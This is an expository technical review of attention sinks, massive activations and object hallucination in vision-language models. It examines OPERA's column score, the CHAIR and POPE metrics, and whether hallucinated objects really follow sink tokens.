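# Attention sinks and hallucinated objects in vision-language models

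## Attention, sink tokens and object hallucination

A vision-language model is a language model that receives an image as a series of tokens and answers in text. Its descriptions of photographs often name things that the photographs do not show, an error called object hallucination. These models also give a few tokens far more attention than their content explains. These include the first token of the prompt, full stops and commas in the text, and patches of plain background in the image. *OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reported that hallucinated objects tend to follow such tokens in the generated text. Many later methods try to reduce hallucination by penalizing attention to them or redirecting it.

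Whether such a method can work for the stated reason depends on what the heavily attended tokens do. They may contribute almost nothing or carry a summary of the earlier text. Language models seem to contain both kinds of token, and an attention map does not distinguish them.

### From image to caption

The vision encoder, usually a transformer pretrained on images, divides the picture into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector. A smaller network, the projector, maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes these image tokens much as it processes words. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the language model's full input as system instructions, then the image tokens, then the user's question and any text generated so far.

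The number of image tokens varies widely between models. Of the four that Huang and colleagues tested, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 represent an image with 32 tokens, while LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra use 256 or 576. In the latter two, hundreds of image tokens therefore compete for attention with a few dozen words.

The language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a decoding rule picks one, and the model runs again with that token added to the input. Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so every word of the caption can attend to the image, but only later words can attend to a full stop in the caption. If the model wrongly writes "bench", that word stays in the input for everything that follows.

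### Attention weights and value vectors

Tokens exchange information through attention. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, and each head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. For the token at position $i$, the head compares its query $q_i$ with the keys of all tokens up to that position and turns the results into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

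Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. The exponentials and the division form the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and ensures they sum to 1. The output $o_i$ is a weighted sum of value vectors. The layer applies another linear map to $o_i$ and adds the result to token $i$'s hidden state, the running vector for that token.

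An attention map shows only the weights. Each token's contribution to token $i$ is its weight times its value vector, so a token with a large weight can still contribute very little. For example, if a head sees two tokens with scores of 4 and 1.8 before the softmax, their weights are about 0.9 and 0.1. If their value vectors are (0.01, 0.02) and (3, −2), they contribute about (0.009, 0.018) and (0.3, −0.2).

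| Case | Weight on first token | Weight on second token | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As computed | 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.309, −0.182) |
| First token's value set to zero | 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.300, −0.200) |
| First token removed, weights rescaled | none | 1.0 | (3.000, −2.000) |
| 0.4 of the weight moved to the second token | 0.5 | 0.5 | (1.505, −0.990) |

The first token has nine times the weight of the second but contributes about one eighteenth as much, so erasing its value vector barely changes the output. But removing the token altogether increases the second token's contribution tenfold, because the first token's weight then goes to the second. Redistribution moves weight from such tokens to others, usually image tokens. The last row shows why this can have a large effect even if the token that lost the weight was contributing nothing.

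### Why language models have sinks

A sink token is a token that receives a large share of attention whatever the query is. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the usual explanation for sinks with a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a language model from Google. The head responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Most of the time there is no apostrophe, but the attention weights must still sum to 1, so the head places its attention on the beginning-of-sequence token. That token has the smallest value vector in the paper's example, so the head has almost no effect.

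The term "attention sink" comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They found that beyond its bottom two layers, Llama-2-7B attends heavily to the initial token across all layers and heads. They discovered this while trying to save memory on long texts. When a model kept only the most recent tokens, it collapsed as soon as the first few dropped out. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 5,158 when it kept only the last 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four and the last 1,020. Perplexity was 5.60 when Xiao and colleagues replaced those first four tokens with line breaks, so the words themselves hardly mattered. They argue that the first tokens become sinks because all later tokens can attend to them, which makes them the easiest to train as a place to put unneeded attention.

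In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the sum-to-one rule causes attention sinks by training small models with different attention functions. They counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. With softmax, 18.18% of heads met that criterion. With a sigmoid function and no normalization, which lets a head give low weight to every token, 0.44% did, and the model predicted text about as well. When they restored normalization but kept the sigmoid, the figure rose to 30.24%. This is about as direct as such evidence gets, though Gu and colleagues claim only that the rule is at least part of the cause.

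The same study found that the first token in LLaMA3-8B has an unusually small key and value, but its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which gives it a high attention score. The key thus works like a constant bias. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues gave each head an additional learnable key with its value fixed at zero. The sinks moved from the first token to the additional key, which became a sink in 73.34% of heads. As the researchers increased the size of the fixed value, the sinks moved away from the additional key. Training therefore led the heads to put attention where it added little to the output.

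Attention sinks occur alongside unusually large values in the hidden states. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few values in a hidden state can be thousands of times larger than the rest, always in the same few dimensions. In LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations reach about 2,600 in dimension 1415 and about 1,500 in dimension 2533, compared with a median of 0.2. They appear abruptly after a single early layer, and from the next layer on, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced their appearance to a single channel in the input to one feed-forward layer.

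The tokens that have massive activations differ between models, which matters for studying captions. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token and the first full stop or line break have them. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, several delimiters and weak words such as "and" or "of" can have them. Kang and colleagues give LLaMA-2 as the base of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the most studied vision-language models. If the prompt of such a model already contains a full stop, the finding for LLaMA2-7B gives no reason to expect massive activations on the caption's full stops, so heavy attention to them would need another explanation.

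Sun and colleagues also ran an experiment that is relevant to any attempt to disable a sink. They set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, at most four numbers per input, to zero at the layer where they first appear, and average accuracy on five question-answering tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set these numbers to their average over other texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model needs the values to be present, but they carry no information about the particular input. Sun and colleagues also found that the sink tokens' contribution to the attention output is nearly identical for every token that attends to them. A sink may therefore add a nonzero constant, which carries no information about the text or the image.

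Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because attention that goes to a sink does not mix tokens together. Too much mixing, over many layers or a long context, can make token representations too alike to be useful. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B ("greatest" to "best"), the change spread much further through the other tokens if they had removed the beginning-of-sequence token. Larger models should need more of this protection, and the share of heads with a very strong sink (average weight above 0.8) does rise from 46% in LLaMA 3.1 8B to 78% in the 405B version. This trend is weak evidence, since it rests on three models that differ in more than size. Barbero and colleagues call sinks necessary for learning from long contexts, but the sigmoid models of Gu and colleagues suggest a weaker claim. At 1 billion parameters, such a model had almost no sinks and a validation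 loss of 3.10, against 3.07 with softmax. A transformer may need some way for a head to stay idle, which softmax models learn to do with a sink.

### High-norm patches in the vision encoder

Vision transformers have similar tokens. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examined DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, and found that about 2% of its patch tokens leave the encoder with roughly ten times the norm of the others. These patches look much like their neighbours and often lie in uniform background. An encoder sink is an image token that already has such a norm when it leaves the vision encoder. It may or may not become a visual sink, which is an image token that absorbs attention inside the language model. Kang and colleagues found visual sinks with massive activations in the same dimensions as the first text token.

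Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the high-norm tokens to test what information they contain. The tokens held less local information than ordinary ones, with a classifier identifying a patch's position in the image 22.8% of the time, against 41.7% for ordinary patches. They held more information about the whole image. From one randomly chosen high-norm token, a classifier named the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy, against 17.1% from an ordinary token. They concluded that the encoder reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image. When they trained encoders with a few additional tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image, the high norms disappeared from the patches.

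Sun and colleagues interpret the registers differently. They took DINOv2 models with registers, replaced every register at every layer with its average over 10,000 images, and measured classification accuracy on ImageNet. The largest model scored 87.0% before and after, and three smaller ones changed by at most 0.2 points. This suggests that the registers are constants too. The result is compatible with Darcet and colleagues' finding that information about the image can be read out of high-norm patches. Sun and colleagues tested registers, not patches, and showed only that one task does not depend on image-specific information in the registers. A token may hold information that the rest of the network never uses, or uses only for some tasks.

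*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that editing the activations of the neurons that create the high-norm tokens imitates registers without retraining, so the method can be used on an existing encoder. According to *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025), tokens with this kind of artifact can also have a low norm, so a search by norm alone will miss some of them.

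### Tokens that gather information and pass it on

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives very high attention and carries little information. It is safer to define sinks by attention alone and then test how much information they carry, because some heavily attended tokens do carry content.

The best-known case comes from *Label Words are Anchors* (2023), a study of prompts that contain a few solved examples, such as film reviews each followed by "positive" or "negative". In the shallow layers, these label words, or "anchors", gather information from the example before them. In the deep layers, the model draws on them to make its prediction. Huang and colleagues cite this result to support their account of captions, in which a full stop or similar token summarises the preceding text, later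 words rely on that summary token, and the image loses influence. The analogy is suggestive but loose, because the task depends on the meaning of a label word, whereas a full stop is the kind of token on which other researchers find sinks.

The two accounts make different predictions about a caption whose first sentence mentions a road and whose second sentence attends heavily to the full stop between them. If the full stop is a summary, its value vector should depend on the first sentence. Replacing that vector with one from a full stop in a caption about a kitchen should then make "car" less likely and "oven" more likely, and preventing the full stop from attending to the first sentence should weaken the summary. If the full stop is a sink, its value vector is tiny or much the same in every caption, so neither change should have much effect. Deleting the token or setting its hidden state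 to zero cannot decide between the two accounts, because experiments by Xiao and by Sun show that a model can break down when it loses a token that carried no content.

A token could also be a sink in most heads and a summary in a few. Averaging the attention matrix over heads would then hide the few heads in which the token acts as a summary. The average would show only one bright column, the vertical stripe that appears when many successive tokens attend to the same earlier one.

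### Counting invented objects

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines object hallucination as a description containing objects that are inconsistent with the image or absent from it. Descriptions can also get colours, counts and positions wrong, but the two standard measures leave out these errors.

CHAIR, the older measure, comes from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It has two versions:

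$$\text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with at least one invented object}}{\text{all captions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

Lower scores are better on both metrics. In one of their examples, a captioning model described a photograph of a woman on the phone as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The scorer puts each noun into the singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms for the 80 object types of COCO, a collection of annotated photographs. Here it finds a person, a cell phone and a bench. It then compares these with the objects that human annotators outlined or mentioned in their own captions, which don't include a bench. CHAIR_I is therefore 1/3, because one of the three objects is hallucinated, and CHAIR_S is 1, because the caption contains a hallucinated object.

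A second model's caption mentions only a woman talking on a cell phone and scores 0 on both metrics. Across the two captions, CHAIR_S is 50%. Pooling the objects gives a CHAIR_I of 20% (one hallucinated object out of five), while averaging the two captions' scores gives 16.7%, so anyone comparing papers needs to check which method each one used.

Huang and colleagues print these formulas the other way round, with the share of objects under CHAIR_S and the share of captions under CHAIR_I. This must be a slip, because their results don't fit the printed formulas. They describe both scores as averages. A caption scores 1 if it contains any invented object and 0 if it contains none, and its share of invented objects can never exceed that score, so the average share of objects can't exceed the share of captions. Yet CHAIR_S is the larger number throughout their result tables, for instance 45.0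 against 14.7 for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The tables evidently follow the original definitions, so their columns can be read as labelled. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) follows the same evaluation protocol and prints the formulas in the original order, as does *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026).

A more serious weakness of CHAIR is its dependence on length. One invented object makes a caption count as bad, and a longer caption has more chances to include one. Li and colleagues gave models two similar instructions, one asking for a short caption and the other for a brief description. mPLUG-Owl's captions averaged 36 words with the first instruction and 99 with the second, and its CHAIR_S rose from 25.4 to 76.8. Any method that shortens captions will therefore look as if it reduces hallucination. CHAIR also doesn't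 count invented objects outside the 80 types.

Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a steadier alternative, in which the model answers yes/no questions about whether a named object is in the image. Half the questions are about objects that are present. For the photograph above, the correct answer to "Is there a cell phone in the image?" is yes, and the correct answer to "Is there a bench in the image?" is no. The absent objects are sampled in one of three ways: at random, from objects that are frequent in the dataset, or "adversarially", from objects that often occur together with what the image does show. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a common version that uses 500 images from each of three datasets and six questions per image for each sampling method, or 27,000 questions in all. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language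 Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) is a recent example of a paper that uses POPE.

The harder samplings reflect a finding about why models invent objects. In most of the models that Li and colleagues examined, around half of the invented objects were among the ten most frequent in COCO. A model that has seen many tables with chairs will tend to add a chair when an image shows a table without one, and this explanation doesn't involve attention sinks.

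POPE scores also need careful interpretation. Papers often report F1, which combines precision (how many of the yes answers were right) with recall (how many of the present objects got a yes). A model that answers yes to every question has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%, and some early models came very close to this. The answers are also only a few words long. Huang and colleagues note that the attention pattern they blame for hallucination may hardly have room to form in such short answers, and they give this as the reason their method gains little on POPE.

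## Measuring a column of attention on generated text

Huang and colleagues started with attention maps of captions the models had already written. In such a map, each row shows one token's attention to earlier tokens. Columns of high attention often fell on tokens with little content, such as full stops and quotation marks, and invented content often began within ten tokens of one of these columns. In one example, InstructBLIP captioned a picture of a young man on a skateboard. After the full stop of a sentence ending in "away from him", the model added a hallucination, "Additionally, there are two cars parked in the area".

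A column alone does not indicate that a model has invented an object. Columns on punctuation also occur in text-only language models, where *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that commas, full stops and line breaks draw high attention across many layers and heads. Columns also accompany faults other than invented objects. When MiniGPT-4 got stuck repeating a sentence about an oven, Huang and colleagues found columns at regular intervals in its attention map.

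### The summary-token hypothesis

In Huang and colleagues' explanation of the link, the model gathers the important content of the preceding text in a few summary tokens as the caption grows. Later tokens attend strongly to the nearest summary token and less to the image tokens, which are usually near the start of the input. A single summary token can't hold all the detail of the image and the text before it, so visual information weakens as it passes from one summary token to the next. The model then adds whatever its training makes likely, such as cars if an earlier sentence mentioned a road. On this account, captions with more summary tokens should contain more hallucinations.

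The attention maps support only part of this account, since they can't show that the full stop holds a summary. In *Intervening Anchor Token*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeat the account, calling these tokens "anchor tokens", but note that the relationship between hallucination and summarizing was still unexplored. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* proposes a similar role for punctuation in reasoning text, also as a hypothesis.

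The claim that visual information fades along a chain of summary tokens holds only if later tokens make less use of direct attention to the image. Every new token can attend directly to every image token, however long the caption is, so visual information does not have to pass through a summary token such as a full stop. The last step does not need a summary token either, since a model could write "cars" after attending directly to the word "road".

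### Computing the score

To detect columns during generation, Huang and colleagues compute a score from the attention weights of the last layer. The calculation has five steps.

1. For each pair of tokens, take the largest attention weight that any head in the layer assigns, then renormalize these maxima.
2. Keep only a window of the last $k$ generated tokens, both as attending and as attended tokens. Image tokens and prompt tokens stay outside the window.
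3. Multiply every weight by a scaling factor $\sigma$, set to 50 by default.
4. Multiply the scaled weights down each column, starting with the token's attention to itself.
5. Take the largest of these products as the score.

If $\omega_{ij}$ is the renormalized weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $t-1$ is the position of the newest token, then

$$s_j = \prod_{i=j}^{t-1} \sigma\,\omega_{ij}, \qquad \phi = \max_{t-k \le j \le t-1} s_j$$

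Here $s_j$ is the score of a single column and $\phi$ is the score of the window.

Two details of the paper can mislead someone implementing this. Huang and colleagues describe $\omega_{ij}$ as the weight that token $j$ assigns to token $i$, but $j$ never comes after $i$ in their formula. A token can't attend to later ones, so $i$ must be the attending token. Huang and colleagues also don't specify which tokens the renormalization covers. They say that models with more image tokens tend to have smaller weights, which makes sense only if the sum still includes the image tokens. The renormalization should therefore come before the window is cut out, as in the list above.

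Suppose a caption has just reached ". There are two" and the window holds these four tokens. With made-up weights, the calculation looks like this:

| Attending token | to "." | to "There" | to "are" | to "two" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "." | 0.10 | | | |
| "There" | 0.08 | 0.04 | | |
| "are" | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | |
| "two" | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Weights × 50 | 5, 4, 3, 3 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2.5 |
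| Product | 180 | 2 | 0.75 | 2.5 |

The window's score is 180, and the column is on the full stop. The rows don't sum to 1 because most of the attention goes to tokens outside the window.

It is important to exclude the prompt from the window, because its first token is usually a strong sink and could otherwise get the highest score for every caption. In Huang and colleagues' code, the user has to supply the position where the response starts. If that position is too early, the score will partly measure sinks in the prompt.

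### Age, scaling and the number of image tokens

Because the score is a product, it depends strongly on the column's length. With $\sigma = 50$, each new token raises a column's score if it gives that column a weight above 0.02 and lowers it otherwise. Huang and colleagues chose 50 for roughly this reason. They wanted weights in a strong column to exceed 1 after scaling, but not weaker ones. A column that receives a steady 0.06 scores 81 after four tokens and about 43 million after sixteen. At a steady 0.01, the score falls from 0.06 to 0.000015 over the same interval. Sixteen tokens is a realistic length, since the default settings of the method's rollback step require a window of more than 15.

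A product is also sensitive to a single small factor. If "two" had given the full stop a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.06, the score would have dropped from 180 to 3, even with the other three weights unchanged. The newest token's score has only one factor, its attention to itself. In the table, "two" outscores "There" before any later token has attended to it.

Changing $\sigma$ can change which column scores highest. At $\sigma = 50$, an older column with ten weights of 0.022 scores 2.6, and a younger one with three weights of 0.03 scores 3.4. At $\sigma = 60$, the older column scores 16.1 and the younger one 5.8. Both settings fall within the range of 40 to 60 that Huang and colleagues recommend. The full stop in the table would score 74 at $\sigma = 40$ and 373 at $\sigma = 60$.

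Huang and colleagues tested five values of $\sigma$ in the complete method, which uses the score to steer generation. For Shikra, CHAIR_S fell from 45.4 at $\sigma = 40$ to 33.8 at $\sigma = 60$. For LLaVA-1.5, it ranged from 44.5 to 47.8 with no clear trend. They suggest that the best value differs between models because the models have different numbers of image tokens. The arithmetic behind this is sound. If the image tokens' share of attention rose from 20% to 60% and every other weight shrank in proportion, each weight in the table would halve and the full stop's score would fall from 180 to about 11.

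InstructBLIP's CHAIR_S was lowest at $\sigma = 60$, the same value that was best for Shikra and LLaVA-1.5. This is unexpected because InstructBLIP has only 32 image tokens, so its text weights should be larger and it should need a smaller $\sigma$. Hallucination rates test this only indirectly, and measuring the attention weights would settle it more easily.

Researchers who don't need to reproduce OPERA can avoid some of these problems by taking the geometric mean of the weights in each column, excluding the token's attention to itself. This gives 0.066 for the full stop in the table, 0.020 for "There" and 0.010 for "are". The mean doesn't depend on $\sigma$ and doesn't automatically grow or shrink as the column gets longer. It is unreliable when a column has only one or two later tokens, so an analysis should set a minimum number. It is still hard to compare between models with different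 numbers of image tokens.

### Heads and layers

Huang and colleagues take the maximum over heads because they regard a large weight as a sign of the model's confidence. But the maximum doesn't show how many heads assign a large weight. In a layer with 32 heads, one head might give the full stop a weight of 0.60 while the other 31 give it 0.001. The maximum is 0.60, the same as if all 32 heads had given it 0.60, while the average is about 0.02.

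The head with the highest weight can also change from row to row. One head might give the full stop 0.10 from the first token and almost nothing from the second, while another gives it almost nothing from the first and 0.08 from the second. The combined map then shows a column that neither head contains. Before treating a high score as evidence of a summary token, an analyst should compute the score for each head separately and report how many heads have the column.

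The choice of layer also matters. Wei and Zhang (2024), in *DOPRA*, point out that OPERA reads only the last layer, 32, although columns are already visible from about layer 12. Tang and colleagues found that attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B was fairly even in the first layer, but that in the middle and last layers most of it was concentrated in strong vertical lines on the system prompt. OPERA's window excludes those lines, so the columns it finds contain only attention that did not go to the prompt.

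Because the score uses only the last layer, it also can't show whether a full stop gathered a summary in the shallow layers. If full stops work like label words, a last-layer column could reflect the model drawing on such a summary. Testing for this gathering would require looking at what the full stop attends to in earlier layers.

### The delay before a column appears

A column consists of attention from later tokens, so it can't exist when the model writes the full stop. In the worked example, the full stop's score rises from 5 to 20, 60 and then 180. A score of 5 means very little, because any word that gives itself a weight of 0.10 gets the same score. By the time the score is clearly high, the model has written "There are two" and is about to name an object. Huang and colleagues call this delay hysteresis, and acknowledge that the hallucination may already have occurred when the pattern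 becomes visible. They suggest developing a more sensitive measure.

*SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) avoids the delay by not measuring attention. It treats a token as a sink if it is on a fixed list of punctuation marks and connecting words such as "and" and "or". This works immediately, but it flags every comma, including those that no later token attends to. Results based on such a list therefore may not hold for sinks identified by measuring attention columns.

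In *KVSmooth*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead use the new token's own row of attention weights. They calculate the row's entropy, which is high when the token spreads its attention evenly over earlier tokens, and average it over heads. They reason that a high-entropy token ends up close to an average of everything before it, so its hidden state resembles many others and later tokens will tend to attend to it. If so, a program could predict the token's column as soon as it has processed the token.

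Jiang and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.79 between row entropy and the sum of the weights in a column. Unless the values are first centred on their means, this is weak evidence that entropy can predict which tokens will have columns. Both quantities are always positive, and positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity even when they are unrelated. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, for example, have a similarity of about 0.75. The comparison also uses column sums, whereas OPERA uses products, and the two can rank tokens differently. In the worked example, "There" has a larger sum than "two" (0.08 against 0.05) but a smaller product.

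### What the score implies about the image

Under the summary-token hypothesis, the model neglects the image, but the column score measures only attention among generated tokens. The weights in a row sum to 1, so more attention to a full stop means less attention elsewhere, but the reduction could be in attention to the sink at the start of the prompt rather than to the image. The score is also a maximum over heads, so it can be high when one head attends to the full stop while others attend to the image. A high score therefore does not establish that the model neglects the image, and testing this requires a separate measurement.

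*Attention Reallocation* (2025) provides some support. It tracks attention to different kinds of token as the response gets longer and finds a gradual shift towards the generated text. Some of this shift is expected, because two hundred generated tokens will usually receive more attention in total than ten. The shift also affects the whole caption, so it doesn't explain why one object is invented and another is real.

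*HaloProbe* (2026) compares attention to the image for real and hallucinated objects at the same position in the caption. Attention fell with position for both, and at the same position hallucinated objects often received as much attention as real ones, or more. Much of the remaining difference came from repetition, because captions mention real objects several times and hallucinated ones usually once. When the comparison separated first mentions from later ones, the gap largely disappeared. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models invent objects when they stop attending to the image, although average attention doesn't show whether they attend to the right part of the image or use the information in it.

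*Verb Mirage* (2024), a study of hallucinated actions, found no consistent relationship between hallucination and attention to the image either. It measured the share of last-layer attention that went to image tokens while models answered questions. Models that hallucinated tended to attend less to the image when the correct answer was "yes" and more when it was "no". On multiple-choice questions, there was no substantial difference.

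*Verb Mirage* also points out that OPERA's code rewards high attention to the image while the model generates its first ten tokens. This reward is separate from the column score. Anyone using the released code to test whether columns matter should therefore switch the reward off, or measure its effect separately, before crediting an improvement to the column score.

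## Checking whether hallucinated objects follow the columns

Two papers report that hallucinations tend to come soon after sink tokens. Huang and colleagues found that they often start within ten tokens of a column, and that CHAIR scores rise with the number of summary tokens already in the caption. Shukla and Kira found that 88.4% of hallucination errors fall within five tokens after a sink token. Neither paper reports how often correctly named objects appear this soon after a sink token, so the results can't show that hallucinated objects are more likely than real ones to follow a sink.

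### What each paper counted

Huang and colleagues looked for tokens with a column of attention, though they don't state how strong a column had to be to count. To test whether summary tokens accumulate errors, they generated responses for 5,000 random COCO images, cut each response at its summary tokens and calculated CHAIR for each piece. Pieces with more summary tokens before them had higher scores.

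Shukla and Kira's figure may not hold for measured columns, because they used their fixed list of the usual punctuation and five conjunctions ("and", "or", "but", "so" and "yet"). The figure comes from COCO and HalluBench, a test that also counts errors such as wrong colours and numbers.

### How many words follow a sink anyway

Punctuation and conjunctions are so common that most words in a caption come soon after one. If they occurred exactly every eight tokens, 63% of all positions would lie within five tokens after one. At one every six tokens, the share would be 83%. Irregular spacing lowers these figures because some of the five-token windows overlap. If sinks fall at random, with one every $n$ tokens on average, the share of positions within $w$ tokens after a sink is

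$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^{w}$$

For a window of five tokens, this gives 49% at $n = 8$ and 60% at $n = 6$. So even if sinks had nothing to do with hallucination, between about half and four fifths of the errors would fall inside the window.

The figure for objects is probably higher than for words in general, because nouns often come shortly after a comma or "and". For example, the supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a caption by LLaVA-1.5-7B that describes a woman and a girl under an umbrella, then a car that is really there and a handbag that is not. The phrases "there is a car" and "there is a handbag" both follow a comma, so both objects are four words after a sink on Shukla and Kira's list.

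Of the 91 words and punctuation marks in the whole caption, 14 are on the list, or one in every 6.5. Of the other 77, 48 (62%) come within five tokens after a listed one, as do six of the nine object mentions other than the handbag. Huang and colleagues' wider window is no more selective here. Even if only the full stops had columns, 60% of the text after the first sentence would lie within ten tokens of a column, including both the car and the handbag.

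The meaning of 88.4% depends on the corresponding figure for real objects. Suppose that 15% of the objects a model names are hallucinated, which is close to the CHAIR_I of LLaVA-1.5:

| Share of real objects within five tokens after a sink | Hallucination rate within five tokens | Hallucination rate elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 20.6% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 16.3% | 9.3% |
| 88.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
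| 95% | 14.1% | 29.0% |

The 88.4% figure is compatible with a fourfold increase in hallucination risk after a sink, no increase, or a decrease. Anyone with the original captions and CHAIR labels could check which is true by counting the real objects in the same way.

Shukla and Kira's decoding method, which checks the caption against the image at each sink token, gave LLaVA-1.5 a CHAIR_S of 21.3. When the method ran every ten tokens instead, the score was 39.4. Sinks may therefore mark good moments for a correction. But if sinks come every six to eight tokens, the sink-based version also intervenes more often, and always at the start of a new phrase. A better control would intervene equally often at random positions. It would also help to compare commas that have a column with commas that don't.

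### Later text has more of both

The rise in CHAIR with the number of summary tokens has a different problem. Each cut in a response adds one summary token, so pieces with many summary tokens before them also come late in the response, where hallucinations are more common in any case.

Without using attention, *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) shows that hallucinated objects become more common later in a caption. It divides 1,500 captions by LLaVA-1.5 into 4,989 claims. In the first claim of a caption, 4.12% of object mentions were hallucinated, compared with 6.81% in the second, 9.74% in the third and 17.92% from the fourth onward. If the captions had been divided at summary tokens, the same increase would have looked like an effect of those tokens.

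*IKOD* (2025) compares objects within the same caption and finds that hallucinated ones come later in all eight models it covers, by 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points, so differences between images don't explain the pattern.

The summary-token hypothesis is one of several possible explanations for this. Another is that models mention large, obvious objects first and then move on to small or unclear ones, which they get wrong more often, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. That order would produce more hallucinations after more full stops even if the full stops had no effect.

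### How well position alone predicts hallucination

Chen and colleagues tested how much of the apparent link between attention and hallucination comes from an object's position in the caption. Using six models' captions of 5,000 COCO images, they compared several scores meant to detect hallucinated objects. One score, SVAR, adds up an object word's attention to the image. Another, PAS, adds up its attention to the caption so far, so it is the closest of these scores to the summary-token hypothesis. Their baseline used only the object's position in the caption.

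The table gives each score's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated object scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 50% is chance.

| Model | Position alone | Attention to the image (SVAR) | Attention to the caption (PAS) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.4 | 81.1 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.2 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.5 | 88.7 | 89.1 |
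| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9 | 79.3 | 77.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.0 | 81.0 | 78.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 72.2 | 76.2 | 74.9 |
| Average | 79.7 | 81.3 | 81.2 |

Token position works about as well as attention scores on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which much of the work on sinks uses. On the other three models, attention scores do somewhat better, by up to 5.4 points.

A similar AUROC doesn't prove that the attention scores depend on position, since two different signals can be equally good. To test this, Chen and colleagues took objects in the fifth sentence of a caption or later, deleted all the preceding sentences and recalculated the scores. This moves the object earlier, but it also removes the content of those sentences. In a second version, they replaced the sentences with generic text unrelated to the image, which removes the content but leaves the position almost unchanged. By comparing the two,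 they estimated that position accounts for 93% of the drop in SVAR and 98% of the drop in PAS on LLaVA-1.5-13B.

The result for PAS makes sense because PAS is a sum over all earlier caption tokens, so it tends to grow as the caption does. The result for SVAR is more surprising, because SVAR is meant to measure how much the model uses the image. Yet when Chen and colleagues kept the captions and replaced each image with a blank grey one, both scores detected the hallucinations nearly as well as before, so what they detect on LLaVA-1.5-13B has little to do with what is in the image.

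None of this tests columns directly. PAS would be the same whether an object token spread its attention evenly over fifty earlier tokens or put the same total on one full stop. The column score must also predict hallucination better than position does before it can count as a sign of hallucination, and OPERA's comparison of early and late pieces doesn't show that it does.

### Changing the context

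If position and the number of summary tokens normally rise together, experiments that separate them are more useful than further counts. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) changed the information available to the model and measured where hallucinations appeared. They scored each object's position as its token index divided by the response length, and tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 on 500 COCO images.

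In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues cropped the images to a central square of about a third of the original area and adjusted the annotations to match. In another, they put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked for other details. Hallucinations came earlier in both, and their average position moved earlier still when more description was added to the prompt. Zheng and colleagues conclude that length itself is not the cause. They think a model starts to hallucinate objects to complete its answer when it has run out of things it recognises.

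The cropping experiment is more useful than the prompt experiment for judging the summary-token hypothesis. Adding sentences to the prompt also adds full stops, which could act as summary tokens even though OPERA's window excludes them. Cropping adds no text. If hallucinations come after fewer summary tokens when images are cropped, the number of summary tokens can't be the only factor. However, the position score is relative, so it doesn't show how many summary tokens came before each object. Cropping can also make objects harder to recognise by cutting them off at the edge.

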